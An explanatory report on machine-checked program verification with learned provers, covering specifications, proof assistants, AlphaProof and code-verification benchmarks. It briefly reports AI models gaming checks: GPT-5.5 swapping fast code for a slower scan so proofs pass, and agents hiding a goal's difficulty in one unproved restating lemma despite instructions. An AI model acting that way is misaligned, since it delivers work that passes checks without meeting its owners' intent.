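# Using learned theorem provers to verify machine-generated programs: what has been shown and what remains unverified

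## What it means to prove a program correct by machine

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as it should. Testing, the usual alternative, runs the program on a selection of inputs and misses any fault that those inputs do not trigger. A proof covers every input, but someone has to state in a formal language what the program should do, and the proof has to be detailed enough for a computer to check each step.

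Until recently, people wrote such proofs by hand, and few programs justified the effort. AI models now write proofs as well as code. A learned prover is an AI model, used alone or within a search procedure or agent loop, that produces formal proofs for a checker to accept or reject. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, known for its olympiad mathematics. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects these systems to make verification cheap just as machine-written code makes it more necessary, and he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. How well a proof can replace human review depends on what it establishes. A function that sorts a list illustrates most of the difficulties.

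### Specifying a sorting function

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must or must not do. It usually consists of a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. Suppose a function takes a list of whole numbers and should return them in increasing order. An obvious postcondition is "the output is sorted", meaning no element is larger than the one after it.

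A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements that could be out of order. Appel (2013) set students a similar exercise for an array, whose length cannot change, in which they fill the array with zeros and then prove that the result is sorted.

The missing requirement is that the output be a rearrangement of the input. In *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a function f counts as a sorting algorithm if, for every list l,

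permutation (f l) l ∧ IsSorted (f l)

where ∧ means "and". The empty list now fails for any input that has elements. Even "rearrangement" needs care, though. Checking that both lists have the same members works only if no number occurs twice; otherwise the output [1, 2] would pass for the input [2, 2, 1]. The definition has to count copies.

For whole numbers, this repaired specification fully determines the output, since a list has only one sorted rearrangement, but it does not restrict how the program produces that output. *Vero* (2026), a study of AI agents that build verified software, reports that the model GPT-5.5 proved 24 of 49 specifications for a library of sorted containers when it had to verify the existing code. When it could also rewrite the code, it proved all 49, in part by replacing a fast search that halves the range at each step with a plain scan from one end, which is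 easier to prove correct. The specifications did not mention speed, so the slower code satisfied them all.

A theorem can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true for a trivial reason, such as an assumption that never holds, and gives no useful information about the program. A sorting tutorial from Dafny (2023), the project behind a programming language built for verification, contains an example. Its formal definition of "ordered" requires each element between two positions, left and right, to be no smaller than its predecessor, but only where left is greater than zero. The sorting method then applies the definition with left equal to zero. Every array therefore counts as ordered, and a method that did nothing would meet the tutorial's final specification, including the clause that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. The tutorial's code does sort, but the verifier's approval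 is not evidence that it does. Verification still succeeds without the annotation about order, which the tutorial presents as a success of automation.

AI increasingly writes the specification too, through autoformalization, which translates ordinary mathematical or technical text into a formal language. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A benchmark for vericoding* to build thousands of programming tasks. In a random sample of the machine-translated specifications, they found a handful with trivial solutions. In some, the AI had dropped a condition during translation, and in others the human author had left one out.

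### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs that a machine can check. The main ones in this report are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. A proof starts from a goal, which consists of the statement to prove and the available assumptions. A tactic is a command that carries out a proof step. It closes the goal, replaces it with simpler goals, or fails. For the sorting theorem, one tactic splits the "and" into two goals, one to show that the output is a rearrangement of the input and one to show that it is in order. Another tactic starts an induction, which leaves the case of the empty list and the case of a list with one more element, where the result for the shorter list can be assumed. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

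The tactics assemble a proof term, a full record of the argument in the system's core language, and a component called the kernel checks it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions of Lean's logic. Separate checking matters for AI because a wrong proof term will fail the check even if the tactic that produced it is large, badly written or the product of a language model. According to Lean's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst result of a faulty tactic is a confusing error message. But the kernel itself can have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, as happened with Lean in 2026. One defence is to run several independently written kernels on the same proof and look for disagreement.

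Every proof also rests on axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones for ordinary mathematics, and users can add their own. A false axiom can make any statement provable. Lean's *Axioms* uses one to derive 2 = 5 in a single line. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", relies on an axiom that can prove anything, so that people can build the rest of a development before filling the gap. A command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, and it reveals a leftover sorry even if it is in another file. Isabelle has the same placeholder. The team behind seL4, a small operating system kernel, dates the completion of its correctness proof to 29 July 2009, when it removed the last sorry.

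Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file and is responsible for getting it right. The tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem in that file.

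### Annotated code and a loop invariant

In the other main approach, the programmer sees little of the proof. With an automated program verifier such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust, the programmer writes preconditions and postconditions into the code. The tool turns the code and specification into verification conditions, which are logical formulas whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. It then sends them to an automatic solver.

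Loops are the difficulty, because a loop may run any number of times. The remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. Take selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and swaps it into place. This is the part that finds it, in an array a with n elements, starting from a position i with 0 ≤ i < n:

```
m := i;  j := i + 1;
while j < n {
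  if a[j] < a[m] { m := j; }
  j := j + 1;
}
```

The invariant is that i ≤ m < j ≤ n, and that a[m] ≤ a[k] for every k from i to j − 1. In words, m marks the smallest element seen so far. It yields these conditions:

- Entry: if 0 ≤ i < n, the invariant holds for m = i and j = i + 1. The only k to consider is i itself.
- Preservation: if the invariant holds and j < n, it holds again after one pass. Either a[j] is smaller than a[m], and therefore smaller than everything before it, and m moves to j; or a[m] ≤ a[j] and m stays.
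- Exit: if the invariant holds and j < n is false, then j = n, so a[m] is the smallest element from i to the end.
- Array access: whenever the body reads a[j] or a[m], both positions lie inside the array, because 0 ≤ m < j < n.
- Termination: n − j shrinks with every pass and never falls below zero.

None of these formulas contains a loop, and a solver proves them immediately. When a solver fails, the code may be wrong or the solver may need another hint, and according to Dafny's beginner's guide, it can be difficult to tell which.

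The routes also differ in their trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a proved theorem to hold of the running program. Lean's includes a small kernel. Dafny's includes the translation into formulas and the solver, and Lean's developers called it "vast" in a talk. They also criticize solvers as brittle, because at Microsoft small edits to a program could break a proof that had worked. Lean's developers are not neutral, but they acknowledge that generating verification conditions inside proof assistants has not scaled well so far, and they are rebuilding part of Lean to fix this.

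### Propose, check, repair

A learned prover can use either route. In the experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, a language model received a specification with holes for the code and proof, and filled them in. A filter then searched the answer for known ways of cheating, such as a leftover `sorry`, and Dafny, Verus or Lean checked the file. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total. It could change the program as well as the proof between attempts.

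Kleppmann argues that invented nonsense does little harm in this loop, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. That is true of the proof, but the checker doesn't catch a bad specification, which the loop will satisfy just as readily as a good one.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes the loop applied to existing code. A tool translated a short scheduling function from Plonky3, a Rust cryptography library, into Lean. Two theorems about upper limits on the function's result had `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the AI prover Aleph supplied both proofs in February 2026. One of the theorems, as stated, covers only calls with no further input to come. Aleph did well on case distinctions and simple arithmetic. The specifications, loop invariants and harder algebra were still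 left to people, though the sample was small and the researchers expected this division of work to change.

### From intention to hardware

Between what a person wants and what a machine does lie several links, and a proof covers few of them.

| Link | For the sorting function | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Someone wants a list in order | Outside the mathematics |
| Specification | Sorted, and a rearrangement of the input | Assumption: it expresses the intention |
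| Model of the program | The function as the proof tool represents it | Assumption: it matches the source code |
| Proof | The argument that the model meets the specification | Covered |
| Checker | The kernel, or the translator and solver | Assumption: it is sound |
| Compiled program | The machine code | Assumption, unless there is a further proof |
| Hardware | Processor and memory | Assumption: it works as described |

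Projects differ in how many assumptions they remove. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code of their operating system kernel follows an abstract specification. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to machine code, so for the processors it supports, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* no longer lists the compiler and linker as trusted.

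In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy addressed the compilation step with CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C. He proved that if a source program cannot go wrong, for instance by reading outside an array, the assembly code that CompCert produces has the same observable behaviour. Users still had to trust the formal definitions of the two languages; the unverified parser, assembler and linker; the tools that turned the compiler itself into an executable; and Coq. Leroy was least worried about Coq and considered the language definitions the most delicate.

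The part of a program that a proof covers does seem to be reliable in practice. seL4's documentation quotes researchers who spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

A machine-checked proof cannot establish that the specification matches what people intended. Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that seL4's specification is a third of the size of its C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes are easier to find there. This is a good argument for seL4, but it is weaker when a specification is nearly as long as the program.

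### Different properties need different proofs

A proof covers only the properties stated in its theorem, so the meaning of "verified" varies. Memory safety means that a program never accesses memory it should not, for example by reading past the end of an array. The sorting function that returns an empty list is memory-safe. Functional correctness is the stronger claim that the output is correct. Proving it for a C program like seL4 also establishes memory safety, since Klein and colleagues had to show that the code always has defined behaviour.

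A proof that a program returns the right output does not show that it keeps its data secret. A correct sorting function could leave a copy of a confidential list where another program can read it, and a specification that covers only input and output would not forbid this. The seL4 project therefore has a separate proof of confidentiality. That proof covers the places inside the kernel where information could be stored and passed on, but not timing leaks, in which an observer learns something from how long an operation takes.

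A program proved to return correct results may still be far too slow, so its running time needs a separate proof. Dafny's tutorial, for example, sets out to prove that sorting N elements takes fewer than N² comparisons. It counts the comparisons with a variable that exists only for the proof and that the compiler removes.

The last property is guaranteed progress. A function that runs forever never returns a wrong answer, so proving that any result it returns is correct does not rule out a hang. Deleting the body of the loop above would leave its invariant intact. For this reason, verifiers check termination separately, and Klein and colleagues proved that every call to the seL4 kernel returns. In a system meant to run indefinitely, progress can also require that each waiting task eventually gets its turn, which the termination of individual calls does not guarantee.

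### What verification by hand costs

seL4 and CompCert are the usual baseline for judging what learned provers save. The figures come from their original papers; the CompCert line counts follow from Leroy's percentages of a total of 42,000 lines.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | About 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle, with libraries | About 32,000 lines of Coq |
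| Effort | About 20 person-years for the proof, 2.2 for design and code | About 3 person-years in all |

Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. The proof covered only part of the C code, 7,500 lines according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. CompCert needed only five or six lines of proof per line of program, partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own language and could reason about it directly rather than through a model of C.

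About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and the team estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take six. In the first stage of the proof, which dealt with the design and not yet the C code, 80% of the effort went into invariants. Klaus and colleagues still did this kind of work by hand in 2026.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. A feature added later changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

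## AlphaProof and the step from olympiad problems to programs

Learned provers could take over much of the labour that a project like seL4 required. AlphaProof gave the first strong sign of this in July 2024, although the theorems it proved came from school mathematics contests. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described its method in *Nature*. Newer systems have overtaken it, mostly with a simpler method.

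### Proof search as a game

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. In AlphaProof, a position is a Lean proof state (the goals still to be proved), a move is a tactic, and the system wins when no goals remain.

The first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad was to find all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. In Lean, the statement to prove is that the set of all such α equals the set of even integers. A natural first step is to split this into two goals. The first is to show that every even integer qualifies, which is easy because for α = 2k the sum is k·n(n + 1). The second is to show that no other number qualifies, which is harder.

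AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, according to Hubert and colleagues, which is small for a language model. One part reads the proof state and another writes candidate tactics, the proof steps to try next. The network also estimates how promising the state is.

The search starts with six suggested tactics for a state, runs them in Lean and adds the resulting states to a tree. It then picks a state to expand next, weighing the network's estimate against how often the search has already visited that state. When a tactic splits a goal, the proof must close every part. In *AlphaProof Paper*, notes on a post by AlphaProof co-author Julian Schrittwieser, domrigby explains that such a step therefore gets the score of its hardest subproof. In the olympiad example, a split into even integers and all other cases scores poorly if the other cases look unprovable, even if the even integers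 are easy.

### Training on machine-translated problems

The network first trained on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, and then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. People have written too few formal proofs for imitation to go much further, so the system needed statements to prove and had to learn from the proofs it found. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of the company's Gemini model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million, an average of about 80 per problem.

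Some of those translations into Lean surely misstate the original problem, but this does little harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and the network can learn from any proof of it that Lean accepts. AlphaProof also tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts, so it could learn from false statements too. Mistranslation is a serious problem in software verification, because a proof of the wrong statement is of little use to the program's owner.

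Training then repeated a loop:

1. Choose a statement and a search budget.
2. Search for a proof or a disproof.
3. If Lean accepts the result, add its steps to the training data.
4. Update the network, so that later searches start from better suggestions.

Each statement began with a budget of 250 search steps, which grew by 17% after each failure and reached its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. Once AlphaProof could prove a statement reliably, that statement was almost never selected again.

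For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues ran a similar loop on each one separately. The system generated variants of the problem, such as special cases, and trained on them until it could prove the original. This method, which they call test-time reinforcement learning, can involve millions of variants. The table gives the share of past olympiad problems solved at different levels of computation. A TPU-day is one TPU, Google's AI chip, running for a day.

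| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The results in the last row took a thousand times as much computation as those in the second. The gain is about 20 percentage points in algebra and 14 in number theory, but only 7 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

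### The 2024 olympiad result and its conditions

The olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians with long olympiad experience marked the solutions and gave them 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

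The AI systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the AI systems took up to three days on some problems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after three days on one problem.

AlphaProof was not given the answers. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, confirmed that the formal statement left a blank where the even integers belong. However, a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, guessed the answers, producing hundreds of candidates with access to Python, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. A blank in a formal statement also needs care, because Lean would accept an answer that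 an olympiad marker would give no points, such as one that copies the condition from the left side of the equation to the right and so makes the statement true by definition.

Nature Asia reports that Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof has trouble with other kinds of difficult problem and leave these to future research. Their figures show its weakness in combinatorics, and their abstract mentions the days of computation it needed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras, an outside expert, pointed to the human expertise needed for formalization and to the costly training. He added that its successes were in school and undergraduate mathematics, which uses a fairly fixed set of concepts, and he saw no sign that success in advanced research would follow in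 the short or medium term.

### Formal mathematics in 2026

Six months later, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presented AlphaProof Nexus, DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

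In August, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The mathematics was already known. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who has a grant to do the same work, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalization. Anthropic likewise says that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, produced new mathematics, whereas the novelty of the Fermat project was the checking.

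The two distinctive parts of AlphaProof's method are a network trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean tactics and a tree search over proof states. Neither the Erdős results nor the Fermat proof depended on this method. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) surveys later provers, of which Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, is the most similar to AlphaProof. The other systems in the table rely more on a language model in a loop of proposing, checking and repairing.

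| System | How it finds proofs | Use of AlphaProof's method |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | A model fine-tuned for proof search, tree search and informal reasoning | Close relative |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | A model trained to call tools | Specialized training only |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean | None |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | The same model, with AlphaProof as a tool and a shared pool of attempts | As one component |
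| Anthropic's Fermat proof | Dozens of agents running a general-purpose model | None |

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the methods on the nine Erdős problems that their full agent had solved. The basic agent, which never calls AlphaProof, also solved all nine, but the full agent was two to five times cheaper on the two hardest. AlphaProof alone solved none, though this isn't quite a fair test of its method because the team used its search without training on variants. The basic agent also failed on all nine when it used smaller Gemini models, so it needs a strong model.

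The Fermat project also needed careful organization, as large verification projects do. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of the dependencies between theorems and let agents work on separate parts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and that this caught several false statements early.

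### From contest problems to programs

DeepMind's accounts of AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus report no proofs about software. In the closest case, the full Nexus agent found a better schedule of step sizes for an optimization algorithm and proved how fast the algorithm converges. That proof applies to the mathematical algorithm and does not verify any code that implements it.

The evidence about software comes from other systems. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proof service that runs an openly available model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in a loop with Lean. Without special training, the model proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, and 850 of 866 program-verification tasks. At least on benchmarks, then, its skill at finding proofs carries over well from contest mathematics to programs. But benchmark tasks usually supply the statement to be proved, and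 writing that statement is a large part of verifying a real program.

It helps to ask whether each difference between contest mathematics and software makes a proof harder to find, and whether it makes deciding what to prove harder.

| Contest problem | Program | Harder to find a proof? | Harder to know what to prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement in standard terms | Statement built on the program's own definitions | Somewhat | Yes |
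| Mature library | Few existing lemmas | Yes | No |
| Values that stay fixed | Memory that changes | Yes | Yes |
| Usually no loops | Loops that need invariants | Yes | No |
| Usually few cases | Many tedious cases | Longer more than harder | No |
| Final once proved | Code keeps changing | The work recurs | Yes, if the intended behaviour changes |
| Agreed question | Often no agreed statement | No | Yes |

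Anthropic's staff wrote one line of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement of the goal, and the agents wrote everything else. That line uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a tool confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version. An agent's bad definition of an intermediate concept could waste days of work, but it could not change the meaning of the final theorem. A theorem about a program offers less protection, because the program's own definitions appear in the statement. For example, "this function sorts its input" depends on a formal model of the function, of its list type and perhaps of the computer's memory. If any of these models is wrong, a valid proof may be about something other than the real program.

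Even short formal statements can misstate the intended problem. The formalizations of two Erdős problems used an unintended sense of "density", which the sources had left ambiguous, and the Nexus agent proved those versions. After people corrected the statements, it solved the intended versions too. Experts could check those statements against a few lines of mathematics, which is far easier than checking a specification with hundreds of definitions.

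Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their agents did best in fields where Mathlib is mature. A new program has no such library. To show that a sorting function works, a prover may first have to prove basic facts, such as that swapping two elements of a list only rearranges it. Buzzard raised a related objection to AlphaProof in 2024, when Lean could not express even the statements of interesting conjectures in his field. The Fermat project shows that agents can now fill such gaps on a large scale, with a proof containing 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. But those agents had a published argument to follow. Code often comes with no written explanation of why it works, so a prover has to reconstruct one.

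A proof about a program has to account for changes in memory. In a contest problem, x stands for the same number throughout, whereas in a program a[m] can have one value before an assignment and another after it. When selection sort swaps two elements, the proof has to show that every other element kept its value and that the part already sorted is still sorted. If two names refer to the same memory, a change through one also affects the other. Tracking these changes makes proof states longer. AlphaProof's network was built to process about 1,024 tokens, roughly a page, which the state of a realistic program could easily exceed. Current general-purpose models can process far more.

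If a program changes memory, its specification also has to state what must stay the same. Suppose a procedure should add a payment to one bank account, and its specification gives only that account's new balance. A version that also erases every other account would meet the specification.

A loop invariant has to be invented, like the right intermediate claim in a mathematical proof. In AlphaProof Nexus, a general-purpose model, Gemini, and a specialized prover, AlphaProof, divided such work on an Erdős problem about numbers written in base 3 and base 4. AlphaProof proved all but one of the goals that Gemini gave it. Gemini then broke the remaining goal into three smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all. Choosing an invariant is closer to Gemini's part of this work. The seL4 team spent most of its effort in the first stage of its proof on choosing invariants.

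The agents often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in different words, even when instructed not to. The equivalent for a loop would be an invariant that assumes the loop gives the right result. Loops make proofs harder to find, but the checker would reject such a proof and a wrong invariant does not change the specification, so the harm is lost time.

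Olympiad combinatorics hints that AlphaProof itself might have struggled with programs. Many combinatorics problems describe a game or process. Wieser pointed out that simulating a game may suggest a strategy, but a proof has to cover every possible move by the opponent. Similarly, a proof about a program has to cover every possible input. The *Eureka* results suggest that this difficulty matters less for today's general-purpose models.

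Proving a program correct may take hundreds of small, tedious arguments about empty inputs, number limits and error codes, and machines are well suited to this work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that Amazon's cloud storage runs automatic solvers a billion times a day for its security controls, without anyone writing a proof. Those solvers handle only a simple logical language, but a learned prover can go beyond it.

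Every case has to be proved, which is difficult when there are many. A prover with a 99% chance on each of 100 independent cases has only a 37% chance of proving all of them in one attempt. Saving the cases already proved and retrying the rest solves much of this problem. AlphaProof Nexus does this with a store of solved goals that its agents share.

When a program changes, the old theorem still describes the old code, so someone has to prove a new one. Mathematical proofs need some maintenance too. In November 2025, a Lean user reported in the discussion started by Wieser that one of AlphaProof's published Putnam proofs no longer ran because a Lean tactic had changed. The theorem was still proved, though, and anyone could check it with the older version of Lean.

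Such repairs could be difficult by hand, because AlphaProof's proofs are hard to read. The mathematician Floris van Doorn found that its solution to one olympiad problem began with a pointless induction on the number 12, with the whole substantive argument in the first case. A prover can search for a new proof instead of repairing the old one, and this is becoming affordable for ordinary projects. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that AlphaProof's share of the computation cost about $60 per Erdős problem. If the change was meant to alter what the program does, a person also has to revise the specification.

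Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but most programs have no comparable statement of what they should do. Their users may disagree about it, and better proof search cannot settle that disagreement.

Some precautions from mathematics also apply to programs. When Gemini translated the conjectures about integer sequences, the Nexus agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the known opening terms of its sequence. People then reviewed the conjectures it had proved. A programmer can likewise test a specification on examples with known answers, although it could still be wrong for other inputs.

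A prover can also help by showing that a program violates its specification. Somebody then has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

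## Benchmark results for learned provers on code

When a benchmark supplies the specification, the model must either prove existing code correct or write the code and prove it correct. A proof checker then grades the answer, so these scores are harder to dispute than those of most AI tests. Their meaning still depends on where the programs and specifications came from.

### Mathematical provers on conditions from real programs

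In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether provers trained on mathematics can handle software. Their benchmark, NTP4VC, has 600 verification conditions. Half come from real C and C++ projects, including Linux library functions, a routine from the Linux scheduler, a memory allocator and a drone autopilot. The other half come from a gallery of small programs such as sorting algorithms and competition puzzles. People had written the specifications for all of this code and already verified it with Why3, a verification tool, or with Frama-C, which uses Why3 to check C programs.

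Because the projects were finished, automatic solvers could already prove nearly all their conditions with the help of engineers' hints, such as intermediate claims to prove first. Xu and colleagues deleted those hints, and the success rate of Why3's strongest combination of solvers on Why3's own examples fell from about 99% to 62%. They then selected a set of conditions, only 22% of which the solvers could prove, and translated them into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq with about 800 hand-written rules for each language. They kept the loop invariants, so the provers did not have to generate any.

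The best specialized prover proved 2.08% of the conditions in one attempt, and the best general-purpose model, o4-mini-high, proved 1.19%. Conventional solvers proved about ten times as many as the learned provers, even though the conditions were chosen to be hard for them.

Length was probably a large part of the difficulty. The average condition has nearly 600 basic terms, while an olympiad statement usually fits in a few lines. Mathematical provers did much better on shorter theorems about code. In *VeriBench-FTP*, a set of 857 Lean theorems about 140 small programs, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 39.56% within 32 attempts.

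### Goedel-Code-Prover

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for the poor transfer. Textbooks and online forums contain many mathematical arguments, but people rarely write out in prose why a program meets its specification, so models see few examples of how to divide such a proof into manageable parts. Li and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to divide proofs in this way.

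Each task gives the system a program C, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, all in Lean. The goal G is to prove that

∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))

In words, whenever an input x satisfies the precondition, the program's output satisfies the postcondition. The system works in two stages:

1. It takes the most complicated open goal and proposes several lemmas, together with a proof of the goal that uses them.
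2. Lean checks that the lemmas really do imply the goal.
3. A testing tool tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs. One counterexample is enough to discard the whole proposal. This step is needed because a false lemma can imply anything.
4. The lemmas replace the goal, and the process repeats for up to 128 rounds or until there would be more than 32 open lemmas.
5. In the second stage, the model tries to prove each remaining lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempts.

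A proposal can pass both checks and still be useless, for instance if its only lemma restates the goal. AlphaProof Nexus's agents often did this. Li and colleagues therefore score each proposal by how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal:

S = v × max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

D = T × log(e^(d(L₁)/T) + … + e^(d(Lₖ)/T))

Here d is the number of logical and program operators in a statement, L₁ to Lₖ are the lemmas, and T is a smoothing constant. The factor v is 1 if the proposal passes both checks and 0 otherwise. D is close to the operator count of the most complicated lemma.

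For example, one function receives a list in which one number occurs once and all the others occur twice, and returns the number that occurs once. Its correctness statement has 18 operators. One decomposition has two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators. If T is 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. A single lemma that restated the goal would have 18 operators and score zero.

Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty. When Li and colleagues applied it to 14 program-correctness theorems that people had already divided into lemmas, it gave five of the divisions no credit. It was still a good guide to which goals the system could prove on VERINA, one of their test sets. In about 90% of pairs of one proved and one unproved goal, the proved goal had the better decomposition score.

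Larger models generated the training data. GPT-5.2 turned about 5,000 programming problems into Lean, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced 281,000 examples of decompositions and 151,000 of lemma proofs. The model first learned to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve its decompositions, with S as the reward. For lemma proofs, where the only signal is success or failure, it continued to imitate successful examples. Reinforcement learning added only one to three percentage points on VERINA, in a single training run.

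Li and colleagues tested the system on 427 tasks from three Lean benchmarks, whose makers supplied the specifications. VERINA has 189 introductory exercises with code, CLEVER has 161 problems with specifications designed not to give away the solution, and AlgoVeri has 77 classic algorithms. CLEVER and AlgoVeri don't include code, so GPT-5.2 wrote it and the researchers checked it by hand. A task counted as solved only if Lean accepted a complete proof that used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

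Goedel-Code-Prover solved 62.0% of the tasks. The best prover trained on mathematics, BFS-Prover-V2, solved 23.8%, and no general-purpose model exceeded 23.6% on any of the three benchmarks. The comparison was uneven, because the general-purpose models each wrote 128 separate proofs without seeing error messages, whereas Goedel-Code-Prover ran a long search with feedback up to 32 times per task. A single run of Goedel-Code-Prover solved 29.1% of VERINA, compared with 68.8% for 32 runs.

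A more useful comparison swaps parts of the system for untrained models:

| Divides the goal | Proves the lemmas | VERINA tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| No division | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Dividing the goal and checking the pieces added 35 points without any special training. Training both parts added another 14 points and allowed a small model to do better than much larger ones, but most of the gain came from the search procedure.

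### EasyProver and its generated tasks

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) reported much higher scores without training a prover. Its system, EasyProver, runs Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 in an agent loop with Lean. An agent can start other agents to work on a lemma or try another strategy, and those agents can start more. Each has its own copy of the project and sends back only its findings, which keeps failed attempts from filling up the first agent's context. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. No agent can change the theorem, and Lean's comparator tool checks the final file.

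On NTP4VC, where Xu and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 2% in January, EasyProver resolved 597 of the 600 conditions, proving 588 and proving the negations of the other nine. Every condition came from code that had already passed verification, so none should have been false. Something in the extraction or translation must have changed the meaning of those nine.

EasyProver also resolved every task in VERINA and AlgoVeri, and 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that worked in its version of Lean. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so it is unclear how much their elaborate system of agents contributed. The Eureka service scored high on program verification with an openly available model, which suggests that a strong model in a simpler loop can achieve most of this performance.

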